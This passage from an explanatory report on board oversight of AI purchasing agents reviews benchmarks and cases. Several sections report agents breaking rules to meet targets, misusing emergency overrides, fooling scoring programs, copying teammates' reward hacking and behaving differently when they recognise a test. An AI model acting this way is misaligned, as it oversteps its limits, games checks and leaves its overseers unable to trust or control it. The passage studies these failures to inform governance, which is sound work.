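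Across the combinations of wording and fines, the models complied between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Those averages overstate the rule-breaking, because a third of the combinations told the agent that certification was not mandatory. Each combination also had only 25 trials per model. The effect of the wording is still large enough to matter to a board. "We treat suppliers fairly" describes the company without telling anyone to do anything, so rewriting it as a direct requirement may make it work better for an agent, even though it loses some of its meaning.

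A board can also undermine its own policy. Okamoto and colleagues added a board policy that put cost savings first to a prompt that still contained the regulation. Five of the models then complied with the regulation in no more than 4% of trials, whatever the fine. A deadline was at least as damaging. With the weaker wording and a small fine, an urgent request reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model, and no other model exceeded 45%.

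Where a rule appears matters as well as its wording. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 97 workplace assignments that could not be finished without breaking a rule. In some runs the person giving the assignment stated the rule, and in others it appeared only in an internal document.

| Average share of runs in which agents broke the rule | Ordinary request | Told to keep going until finished |
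|---|---|---|
| Person giving the task states the rule | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Rule is in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When persistent agents broke a document's rule, the rule had nearly always already appeared on their screens. Among agents told to keep going, one model broke the documents' rules in 1.0% of runs and another in 89.7%. Lee and colleagues used only models that anyone can download, so the results don't cover the leading products of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The agents also had nobody to ask, whereas a real purchasing agent could ask a manager.

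Many of the assignments gave the agent software with an emergency override that was allowed only under conditions the task did not meet. Using it anyway was the most common violation in the sample that Lee and colleagues examined closely. This is another reason to let only people use the override.

Boards usually keep their policies in documents, and this experiment suggests that agents are most likely to disregard rules kept there. Copying the most important rules into each assignment would probably help, but someone has to choose which ones, because copying a 124-page handbook would be impractical.

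An explicit performance target creates similar pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 scenarios in which an agent could do better on a target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a medical trial had to invite 50 eligible people from a database containing only 30. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no deliberate violations in 80 runs. The other 11 models committed deliberate violations in 16.2% to 62.8% of runs, and nine of them did so in at least 25%.

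Li and colleagues also tried presenting the target as desirable instead of ordering the agent to reach it. The softer wording reduced violations for eight models, by up to 17.5 percentage points, but increased them for three. Telling the agent that a 5% saving "would be welcome" may not remove much of the pressure.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the newest comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers more recent models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes fooling the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that rates for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. (The highest rate in Li and colleagues'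 study was also 62.8%, but for a different model on a different test.) Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. The results are imprecise, with a likely range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but this imprecision is far too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models. Newer models often did better than older ones from the same developer. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. Li and colleagues found less consistent progress among earlier models, with violation rates falling in five product families and rising in four.

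The choice of model may therefore affect compliance as much as the wording of the policy. At many companies, engineers probably choose the model based on price and ability, and the directors who approved the policy may never hear about the choice.

### What a low rate means at 4,000 purchases a day

Even the best of these rates could produce many violations at the invented company. The table applies three of Gray Swan's results to the 252,000 purchases the company makes in a quarter. The last column uses the more realistic guess that a rule conflicts with the agent's target in only one purchase in 20.

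| Share of runs with cheating | Violations a quarter if every purchase presents a conflict | Violations a quarter if one in 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 2,000 | 100 |
| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 10,300 | 520 |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 158,000 | 7,900 |

At 0.8%, the first column gives 32 improper purchases a day, worth about $4 million over the quarter. Most of that money would not be lost, because it would still buy something useful. A hundred human buyers would also break some rules, and none of these studies shows that they would break fewer.

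These figures are calculated from test results, and the company's real rate could be much lower or higher. Li and colleagues say their benchmark cannot estimate how often incidents happen in real use. Researchers design such tests to put agents under pressure, while a routine purchase, such as paper towels, rarely gives an agent a reason to break a rule. If conflicts came up in one purchase in 1,000, the best model would break a rule about twice a quarter.

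Tests can also make agents look better than they are. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Because monitors may also miss violations, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute treats its measurements of cheating as lower bounds. Zhang found misconduct in real programming sessions too, but these are longer than purchases, so the 2% rate doesn't apply directly to purchases.

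Most of these tests cover one agent at a time, but agents in a company may see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. If the purchasing agent consults past orders to learn what the company normally does, one improper order that nobody challenged could become a precedent for hundreds more. Violations would then come in clusters, so a quarter without any would be weak evidence that the next would also have none.

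The company would learn more by testing its own agent, with its own rules, targets and suppliers. Suppose it creates 1,000 realistic purchases in which fairness costs money, including a few quotes with obvious typing mistakes, and the agent handles every one properly. Statistically, the true violation rate for such purchases could still be as high as about 0.3%. If one real purchase in 20 involves such a conflict, that would allow up to 38 violations a quarter. To bring that maximum below one, the company would need about 38,000 test purchases with no violations, and someone would have to decide what counted as fair in each.

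## Changes to limits and systems between meetings

Even after 38,000 successful test purchases, the invented company would have evidence only about the agent it tested, under the limits in force at the time. The agent and the limits can both change before the directors next meet.

Somebody usually needs the power to change a limit between meetings. Suppose a steel supplier announces a large price rise from next month, and the head of operations wants to buy three months of parts early. If the board alone could raise the purchasing agent's $10 million daily cap, the company would lose the saving while it waited for the next meeting. But a limit does not constrain people who can change it themselves, and they can do so in several ordinary ways.

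- The head of operations can raise the cap temporarily. Going from $10 million to $15 million for ten working days allows an extra $50 million of spending. If nobody remembers to lower it again, the extra comes to $315 million over a full quarter.
- A manager can leave the limit alone and make exceptions to it. A hundred exceptions of $50,000 each add up to $5 million, while the written limit for each order is still $10,000.
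- Staff can change how the company measures its spending. If the software starts to subtract the 20% of orders that the company expects to return, a $10 million cap allows $12.5 million of orders a day.
- Staff can put a purchase in a different category. Under the company's matrix, a $200,000 machine outside the budget needs the chief executive's approval. If someone finds a budget line that could cover it, the plant manager can approve it alone.

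A manager could give a good reason for any of these changes. Only the temporary increase alters the number in the written policy, so a director who checked that number would usually see nothing unusual.

### The London Whale

The best-known case of moving limits comes from the US bank JPMorgan Chase. Its Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need elsewhere. A few of the office's London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Their trades were so large that the press began writing about a "London Whale". According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value in the first three months of 2012 and lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

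The office used five kinds of limits and advisories to control its risk. Between January and April 2012, it breached them more than 330 times.

One of the five used value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on no more than one trading day in twenty. On 16 January, the traders' purchases took the office over its limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank's written rules required the office to start reducing its positions immediately unless the people who had set the limit approved a one-off increase.

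A week later, the bank's risk-reporting staff asked the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The staff expected a new way of calculating value-at-risk to have ended the breach by then. Both men replied "I approve". Dimon later told the subcommittee that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk managers. The increase was only 12%, but ten such increases in a row would more than triple a limit.

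Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, temporarily raised its own limit to $105 million. The office exceeded the higher limit within days.

The new model came from the office whose risk it would measure. One of the traders' managers told its designer to keep up the pressure on the bank's Model Review Group, which had to approve it. The reviewers found operational and mathematical problems but approved the model on 30 January, before anyone had fixed them. The bank skipped its usual practice of running a new model alongside the old one for several months. The office's measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, a drop that surprised even the designer when investigators told him about it. The bank later found that the model relied on manual data entry and contained calculation errors, and in May it went back to the old one.

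Halving the measured risk while keeping the same limit has the same effect as doubling the limit. The office's $95 million limit now allowed about $190 million of risk on the old measure. A recommended cut to $70 million would still have allowed about $140 million. To keep the original restriction, the bank would have needed a limit of about $47.5 million. On 6 April, the office's risk was $68 million under the new model, well within the limit, but would have been $192 million under the old one.

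| Change in early 2012 | Who approved it |
|---|---|
| The bank's limit rises from $125 million to $140 million until 31 January | Dimon and Hogan |
| The office's limit rises temporarily from $95 million to $105 million | Drew |
| A new model halves the office's measured risk | The Model Review Group |
| The office's normal limit stays at $95 million under the new model | Nobody, because the office was still reviewing all its limits |

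How the bank categorized its positions also mattered. It described the portfolio as a hedge, meaning protection against losses elsewhere, but could not produce documents showing what it was hedging. JPMorgan's investment bank limited its holdings of each of these instruments. The Chief Investment Office traded the same instruments without such a limit, and Hogan said that a limit would have prevented it from building such large positions.

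### When the directors heard

The bank's rules let the chief executive and the chief risk officer change bankwide limits without asking the board. Dimon, who approved the increase, was both chief executive and chairman of the board. One director therefore knew about the increase, but the usual safeguard of a chief executive telephoning the chair could not work.

The board's risk committee met on 20 March, eight weeks after Dimon and Hogan raised the limit. Hogan attended, but the committee did not discuss the trading strategy or its losses. Drew and her office's risk officer had prepared a presentation for the committee that month, in which the portfolio was part of a category called "International". Three days after the meeting, Drew ordered the traders to stop trading. On 6 April, the press reported the trades, which surprised Hogan as well. JPMorgan Chase's own *CIO Task Force Update*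 (2012) called the office's escalation of the problem poor.

The directors could not have learned much more from the official value-at-risk figures, because the new model showed the office within its limit from the end of January. They would have needed to be told that the model had changed.

People also ignored warnings that still worked, so the raised limit and the new model don't explain the whole loss. In February, a separate risk measure showed a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, very close to what the bank eventually lost, but the office's staff dismissed the figure as "garbage". By mid-April, the office had exceeded one of its credit limits by more than 1,000%.

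JPMorgan also denied that it had changed the model to let the traders take more risk. Its analysts believed that the old model overstated the risk, and a bank should be able to replace a poor model with a better one. Dimon nevertheless told Congress that the new model had allowed the traders to take more risk. Even a perfect model would have had that effect if the bank left the limit unchanged.

A review for JPMorgan Chase's board concluded that directors' practices had not fallen below the required standard, but the board's review committee still recommended more systematic reports to the risk committee about new models, significant limits and the response to serious breaches. A critic quoted in Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013) doubted that a review directed from inside the bank could be unbiased. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, describes the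 review committee as independent, with its own lawyers and expert adviser.

Management gave the Chief Investment Office 260 limits and required it to report large or lasting breaches to more senior people. The subcommittee doubted that this would help much, since staff had already reported the January breach to Dimon. It would have preferred a rule requiring someone to investigate each breach and reduce the position within a few days, without raising the limit.

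Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* quotes a Bloomberg report that JPMorgan changed its model again in 2012, when its investment bank took over most of the portfolio, and that the change reduced estimated risk by 24%. The new model may have been better, but a $100 million limit set before the change would then have allowed about $132 million of risk as measured by the old model.

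The invented company could avoid some of these problems with simple changes. Its software could return the agent's cap to $10 million on a fixed date unless someone renewed the increase. The head of operations, who promised the savings from the agent, should not be the only person who can raise its cap. The company should also tell a director promptly about large changes. JPMorgan Chase's *Committee Charter* similarly requires the chief financial officer to tell the risk committee's chair promptly if he or she believes that a shortage of ready cash could seriously harm the bank between meetings.

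### When the limit stays and the system changes

An AI agent can change while every limit on it stays the same. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 article for the University of Oxford's law faculty, describes how a system can keep its approval, documents and risk register entry while doing a different job from the one people reviewed.

A model's supplier may update it, which can change how it behaves. In some of the product families that Li and colleagues tested, an update made the agent worse at following rules. The company using the system may also change it by connecting it to new data or other software, or by giving it a new task, such as ranking documents that it used to only summarise. If those documents are job applications, the system now helps decide who gets an interview, which exposes the company to different legal risks.

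The change can also happen without anyone modifying the system. Suppose the invented company had first approved its agent only to recommend suppliers, with buyers making the choice. In the first month, the buyers rejected 15% of its recommendations. A year later they reject 1%, and most of them approve the list without opening it. The agent now chooses the suppliers, although it is still approved only to recommend them. The lower rejection rate could also mean that the agent has improved, so the company would have to plant some bad recommendations to find out whether the buyers were still checking.

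Erpenbach recommends treating significant model updates, changes of provider and new connections to the company's workflow as events that may reopen approval. She also wants a periodic "functional continuity review" to check that the system still influences the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when it was approved.

| Change to the purchasing agent | What might go wrong | How Erpenbach's approach would catch it |
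|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates its model | The agent accepts opening quotes more readily | Approval may reopen if the update is significant |
| The company switches to another provider's model | The new model reads the purchasing rules differently | Approval may reopen |
| An engineer connects the agent to the payment system | The agent can pay for goods as well as order them | Approval may reopen |
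| The agent starts reading suppliers' marketing emails | Suppliers have a new way to influence it | The periodic review |
| Buyers stop checking its recommendations | The agent makes the decision | The periodic review |

The last two rows matter because her list of events omits new data and growing reliance, although she names both as causes of change. Reliance grows gradually, so no particular date would prompt anyone to reopen the approval. If the review is annual, the agent could have been making the decisions for most of the year before it takes place.

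The article gives no data on how often systems drift or how much harm results, but its examples are plausible and the possible cost is easy to estimate. If an update made the purchasing agent pay 1% more, the company would lose $2.8 million between two meetings of an average board.

Before switching to an updated version of the agent, the company's staff could run the old and new versions on the same 400 past orders, which would probably reveal a 1% overpayment. JPMorgan skipped this side-by-side comparison. A board could not reconsider the agent after every software update, and it would learn little if it tried, so the directors would need to be involved only if the test went badly or the agent had taken on a new kind of decision, such as paying invoices.

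### Authority that follows the evidence

The opposite proposal is to stop treating approval as an event at all. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, would recalculate an AI system's authority at every decision, giving it more weight when the evidence is good and less when it is poor. The company always has an established process to fall back on, and what it actually does is a blend of the two:

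action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established process's recommendation

The weight α runs from 0, where the company ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes ordering 1,000 bearings and the company's old stock formula gives 600. The company orders 900 if α is 0.75 and 700 if α is 0.25.

To choose α, the method keeps an estimate of conditions that nobody can observe directly. In this example, the bearing market is either normal or heading for a shortage. Yesterday the company thought a shortage had a 10% chance. From past experience, a normal market stays normal the next day 95% of the time, and a shortage continues 80% of the time. Before any new evidence, the company raises its estimate for today to 12.5%.

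The AI system then reads the news and the latest quotes, and produces three things: a probability for each condition, a recommended order, and a statement of how confident it is. Suppose it gives a shortage a 70% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies each of the company's probabilities by the AI's and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

chance of shortage = (0.7 × 0.125) / (0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.875) = 25%

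Next, the method calculates what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how uncertain the company is, from 0 for certainty to 1 when every condition seems equally likely. D measures how far its beliefs have moved since the previous decision, and C is the loss it should expect given those beliefs. If a shortage causes a loss of one unit and a normal market causes none, Belief-at-Risk rises from about 0.05 yesterday to 0.22 today, assuming beliefs were steady yesterday.

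Finally, the method compares a short list of values of α and picks the one with the highest score. The score starts with the expected benefit of the blended action and subtracts penalties for ordinary business risk, for Belief-at-Risk multiplied by α, for departing from the established process, and for the cost of human review. It also includes an estimate of how the current choice will affect later ones. The company acts, records the result and starts again at the next decision.

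The method has the advantage that the AI does not gain authority merely by stating high confidence. But it feeds the AI's probabilities directly into the company's beliefs. If the agent wrongly put the chance of a shortage at 10%, the company's own estimate would fall below 2% and Belief-at-Risk would drop almost to zero, so the penalty for trusting the agent would nearly disappear when the agent was badly mistaken. The method also tracks how reliable the AI has been, which should help eventually, though purchasing results can be slow to arrive.

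### How the method performed

Dixon tested the method on investment decisions, first in simulated markets where the true conditions were known. The table gives average annual growth over 500 simulated runs for each kind of AI system.

| AI system | Established process alone | AI alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, and eventually fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
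| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The blend protected the investor from a bad or failing system but gave up much of the gain from a good one. With the fragile system, the worst fall in value averaged 34.8% for the AI alone, 12.5% for the blend and 11.8% for the established process alone, so most of the protection seems to have come from having a sound established process to fall back on.

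A second test compared the method with five simpler rules, including a fixed weight and a rule that relied on the AI when it sounded confident. The adaptive method scored best in three of four settings. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions back towards the established process did slightly better. The scoring somewhat favoured the adaptive method because it rewarded much the same balance of value and caution that the method was designed for. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the adaptive method's average rank was 3.00 out of six, tied with the confidence-based rule.

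The final tests replayed real market data with stored AI outputs, some deliberately degraded. As the evidence improved, the AI's weight rose from 26% to 76%, as intended, but the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to slightly below zero. Dixon was testing whether authority responded to evidence and does not present the method as a winning investment strategy. A board would want to know why better evidence and more delegation came with worse results.

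None of the tests involved a company delegating authority to a working agent, and Dixon leaves that for future research. Some decisions also cannot be blended. A company can order 700 bearings instead of 1,000, but it gains nothing by paying half of a false invoice.

### Who sets the numbers

Dixon treats the size of each penalty as a managerial choice that reflects how much risk the organisation will accept, and gives the board of directors no role in making it. In the replayed market data, lowering the penalty on Belief-at-Risk from 2.5 to 0.5 raised the AI's average weight from 54% to 75%. A manager could make this change between board meetings by editing one number in a settings file, without changing any authority limit.

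The manager could also change the risk measure rather than the penalty. Dixon says companies could replace the Belief-at-Risk formula with another suitable one. The method multiplies the penalty by Belief-at-Risk, so a new formula that halved the measured risk would have the same effect on the score as halving the penalty. JPMorgan's new model loosened its limit in this way.

The board could still choose the established process, set a maximum for α, say how serious it considers each kind of loss, and decide who may change the penalties or the formula. Few directors could say whether a penalty should be 0.5 or 2.5, but they could judge the consequences if management showed them how much the system would have relied on the agent under each setting during last year's shortage. The board might also let the software reduce the agent's authority at any time but require a person to approve any increase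 above the maximum. If management makes all these choices, the board has approved a method for setting the agent's authority without deciding how much authority the agent should have.

Continuous adjustment would not replace Erpenbach's reviews either. The formula applies only to recommendations that someone has connected to it. If an engineer gave the purchasing agent access to the payment system, the agent could begin paying invoices without any change to the weight on its bearing orders.

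## What the board learns, and when

If the agent did start paying invoices, the directors would find out only when someone told them. They may hear about urgent matters by telephone, but most of what they know about the company comes from the board papers they receive before each meeting. A fact about the purchasing agent has to get through several steps to reach those papers, and AI systems now do part of that work.

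### From the agent's log to the meeting

Suppose a model update makes the agent accept suppliers' opening quotes instead of bargaining, so the company pays the extra 1% discussed earlier, or $80,000 a day. The table shows how this information moves up towards the board.

| Step | What happens to the overpayment | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The ordering software logs every price, but not the agent's messages to suppliers | Software |
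| Filtering | A program picks out late deliveries and breaches of limits, and the overpayment is neither | Software, including AI |
| Summary | A month's 84,000 purchases become one line, "average prices up 1%" | An analyst or an AI system |
| Executive edit | The head of operations adds "in line with the market", which he believes | People, some with AI help |
| Circulation | Directors receive the line on page 60 of their papers, a week before the meeting | People, though some directors have a chatbot summarise the papers |
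| Meeting | Operations gets ten minutes, and nobody asks about 1% | People, with an AI observer at a few companies |

Nobody has lied, and each step is reasonable, since directors can't read 84,000 orders a month. But the first step left out the fact that the agent had stopped bargaining, which would have explained the rise, and nobody could have recovered it from the later summaries.

Software companies now sell AI for the middle steps. Diligent, which makes software for boards, says its AI turns scattered documents into finished board papers, flags risks before meetings and drafts minutes. In April 2026, it announced an agent that identifies, assesses and reports a company's risks, while people decide what to accept (Diligent, 2026). Comments from companies in Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) suggest some management teams already prepare board materials with AI.

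Directors also use AI on the board papers they receive. *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, from the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, describes a Swiss board chair who runs his papers through ChatGPT to generate questions. A director could therefore end up reading an AI summary of a paper that is itself an AI summary edited by an executive.

AI filtering could improve on the older kind. A program that checks for late deliveries cannot detect a change in the agent's messages, but a language model might, if the company keeps them. However, a company that automates the summary loses the chance that an analyst, after a week on the figures, will mention over lunch that the agent no longer seems to haggle.

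Executives' control over what the board sees was a weakness long before AI. According to another INSEAD Knowledge article, executives may select information to show success and hide failure, and directors often receive it just before the meeting.

### How long a fault waits

A fact that gets through every step still has to wait for a board meeting. If the board meets every T days and a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, the average wait from the start of the fault to the next meeting is T/2 days. At the average large US company, with 7.1 meetings a year, T is about 51 days and the average wait is about 26. The invented company's agent would make about 71,000 purchases in that time, worth $142 million. With four meetings a year, the average wait would be about 46 days and the agent would make about 126,000 purchases.

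Uneven spacing makes the wait longer. The general formula is

average wait = E[T²] / (2E[T])

where E means the average over all the gaps between meetings. Long gaps count for more because they contain more days on which a fault can begin, and a fault that begins in a long gap also tends to wait longer.

A board might hold four quarterly meetings a year and, after one of them, three special meetings a week apart to discuss a takeover bid. Seven evenly spaced meetings would make the average wait for the next meeting 26 days, but with this spacing it is 41 days, only about four days shorter than with no special meetings. Even that reduction is doubtful, because directors who meet about a takeover will probably not discuss purchasing.

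The meeting schedule accounts for only part of the delay. A fault may take some time to show up in the company's figures, and staff have to close those figures before they can write the papers. If the overpayment takes 30 days to become visible and the figures close 21 days before each meeting, the average delay is

30 + 26 + 21 = 77 days

By then the overpayment has cost $4.2 million. Doubling the number of meetings would save 13 of the 77 days. Closing the figures one week before the meeting instead of three would save 14 days, and the directors would probably prefer it.

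These averages apply to faults that reach the board through its papers. Directors should hear about a large fraud sooner, by telephone, and managers will fix many smaller faults before the directors need to know. But a fault can also go unreported for longer than the formula predicts if nobody raises it at the meeting, as happened at JPMorgan's risk committee in March 2012.

### How many records someone would have to read

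A director who distrusted the summaries could ask for some of the agent's original records. If a fault affects a share p of purchases, the chance that n randomly chosen records contain no case of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p records. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

| Purchases with the fault | Faulty purchases in a quarter | Records to read | Reading time at a minute each |
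|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,520 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 252 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 30,000 | 500 hours |

If the board papers included 20 sample orders, the directors would have about a 2% chance of seeing a fault that affects one purchase in 1,000. An internal auditor could check the 3,000 records in little more than a week. Checking the 30,000 would take one person about three months, and the agent would have finished another quarter by then.

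The auditor has to choose the records at random from the whole quarter. Three thousand consecutive orders cover six hours of the agent's work and would miss a fault that appears only at the end of the month. If the head of operations picks the sample, the formula doesn't apply.

It also assumes that the reader recognises the fault. If she spots only half the cases she reads, she needs twice as many records, or 6,000 for a fault that affects one purchase in 1,000. The overpayment affects nearly every purchase, so the first record would probably contain it, but a part that costs $2,020 looks as normal as one that costs $2,000. She could read all 252,000 orders without noticing the overpayment unless she had outside prices to compare them with.

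Directors who find one case also can't easily tell how many others there are. One faulty order in a sample of 3,000 is consistent with anything from about two to about 470 in the quarter. They would know that the fault exists, but not whether to worry about it.

### What directors receive between meetings

*What Directors Think 2026* (Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute, 2026) surveyed more than 200 directors of US public companies in autumn 2025. The survey included a question about how often their boards receive real-time or near-real-time data on operating performance between meetings.

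| Always | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 38% | 37% | 13% | 3% |

The last three groups make up the 53% of directors who do not often receive such data. Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute describe the 53% as a difficulty for oversight and later describe the other "nearly half" as a sign of progress. With about 200 respondents, the margin of error is around seven percentage points, so it is unclear which group is larger among directors as a whole. Diligent sells software to boards and stands to benefit if they want more data.

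Live data lets directors learn facts without waiting for a meeting, but only facts that the data contain. At most of these companies, operating performance probably means sales, output and costs. A live chart of the purchasing agent's spending would show the expected amount, about $8 million a day, so even a director who checked it every morning would not discover the overpayment from it.

Directors still depend heavily on management for information. When asked to choose up to two sources that most help them with legal compliance, 58% picked management's reports and 56% picked reports from internal audit or the risk committee. Only 28% picked the expertise of independent directors.

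Only 8% of them recommended longer or more frequent full board meetings, while 42% wanted fewer presentations and more discussion, and 40% wanted AI tools for board work.

Many directors already use such tools privately. *What Directors Think 2026* cites other research by the same two organisations in which 66% of directors said they used AI for board work, such as preparing for meetings. Yet when Deloitte surveyed corporate secretaries, company lawyers and similar staff in spring 2026, 71% of those at public companies didn't know whether their boards had used AI for meetings in the previous six months. Most likely, directors are pasting their papers into a chatbot at home without mentioning it. Only 8% of the public companies expected a person to review the output or check it for accuracy.

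### Whether AI tools can narrow the gap

Economists call the gap between what executives and directors know an information asymmetry. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Stanford University's corporate governance researchers, argues that AI will reduce it by letting directors search and combine public and private information themselves, look for trends, and ask about matters that management left out of its presentation. Jørgensen (2026) makes a similar case in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum, and expects oversight to become more continuous as boards monitor risks in real time. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards.

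Neither work measures the gap before and after a board adopts AI, so these are predictions. They concern two different problems: directors lack the time to absorb all the material they receive, and some important information never reaches them. AI can help with the first because it can read 300 pages in a minute and list the figures that have changed since the last meeting. Whether it helps with the second depends on what the company lets it read.

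In the overpayment example, a tool that reads only the board papers would find the head of operations' explanation and nothing to cast doubt on it. If the tool could also look up published prices for steel and bearings, it might find that the market had been flat, which would give the board a good question for the meeting. With access to every order and message, it could probably detect that the agent had stopped bargaining.

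Diligent sells an "AI Board Member" that reads board papers, committee minutes, policies and past decisions, along with company filings, news and comparisons with similar firms. The outside material lets it do more than summarise, but for the company's own affairs it relies largely on records management has already filtered. One chair interviewed by INSEAD's researchers asked how AI could make a board more independent of management if it had learned only from management's data.

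INSEAD Knowledge gives an example of how a filtered record can mislead a board. A board approved a health and safety plan based on surveys of the company's employees that left out its contractors. Accidents fell among the employees and rose at the contractors' sites. An AI tool analysing the same surveys would also have lacked the contractors' answers, though a good one might have flagged the omission.

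A tool with full access could still miss the same problems as the purchasing agent, especially if both use the same model. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, warns of a new kind of groupthink among directors if they rely too heavily on a tool that few of them understand. Directors who once read the board papers differently might all arrive with the same five questions from the same chatbot.

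Executives can use the tools too, and Larcker and colleagues expect them to rehearse presentations by asking an AI system to find weaknesses in their proposals. Some will fix the weaknesses, and others will just prepare better answers. If management and the board buy their AI from the same company, the head of operations could test his half page on much the same software that the directors will use to question it.

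Wider access also makes it easier for directors to start managing. The invented company's directors could ask their tool why a plant had changed its supplier of gloves. The plant manager would spend an afternoon replying and might check with the directors before changing suppliers again. The directors would then be helping to make decisions they are supposed to judge. Larcker and colleagues ask when directors with this much information come close to being managers, and who will stop them from becoming managers, but do not answer either question.

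The law generally lets directors rely on what management tells them unless they see warning signs, and a tool that reads everything will produce many of them. Larcker and colleagues think boards may not want unrestricted access for that reason. Software companies usually promise that directors will spend less time preparing for meetings, but Larcker and colleagues expect them to spend much more, because people will demand more of directors who have more information.

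On present evidence, the case for AI tools is good when directors have too much to read. The larger claim, that directors will know nearly as much as executives, depends on access that few boards seem to have and some may not want.

### Experiments with AI in the boardroom

In the most direct comparison of AI and human boards, researchers from INSEAD and the Wharton School gave the same business case to six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots (Stern, 2026, *Aye, robot*). Human experts and AI systems then scored each board's meeting on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts and the chair's performance.

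The AI board did better on almost everything. The human boards went back and forth over their options and made little use of the documents they had received in advance, while the AI board quoted figures from them and resolved discrepancies as it went. Assessors thought the AI board was weaker on the informal and personal side of governance. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the article reporting the experiment, concludes that AI boards will not replace human ones but can help them plan, test options and find blind spots.

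The experiment tested one AI board on one case, and some of the assessors were AI systems that may have preferred writing like their own. More importantly for the information gap, the researchers gave every board the same documents. The experiment therefore supports the claim that AI can read board papers more thoroughly than busy people do, but it did not test whether AI would find anything management had left out.

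From October 2023, researchers from the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, joined executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with revenue of $85 million. They gave the agenda to ChatGPT and shared its suggestions as each item came up, including arguments for and against moving all production to outside manufacturers. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, reports that AI was most useful for interrupting habits of thought and slowing the discussion down, and that it needed people who would question its answers. The researchers judged success largely by interviewing the two brothers who run the firm, and the participants were managers who already knew what was happening in their company.

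Several companies have gone further and given AI a standing place on the board. The first well-known case was Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm that appointed an algorithm in 2014. Bana and Julka credit the algorithm with helping to save the firm from financial collapse, while INSEAD Knowledge describes it as just a faster data analyst. Lloyds Banking Group has been more cautious. It told Retail Banker International that it was trialling AI tools to help prepare for board discussions.

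International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, appointed a non-voting AI observer called Aiden Insight in 2024. At a board meeting that November, according to IHC (2024), Aiden recommended a task force to collect unpaid bills, stronger governance, refinancing to reduce the cost of debt, and going ahead with a share buyback. The following May, IHC (2025) reported that Aiden had advised improving tax planning and staying disciplined about investment. Most of this would suit almost any large company. The advice on unpaid bills was more specific, but the finance department presumably knew about those bills already. Directors can also ask the system questions, which it answers using financial figures that have already been analysed. IHC's press releases are the only evidence on how well this works, and they contain no example of Aiden finding something that management had missed.

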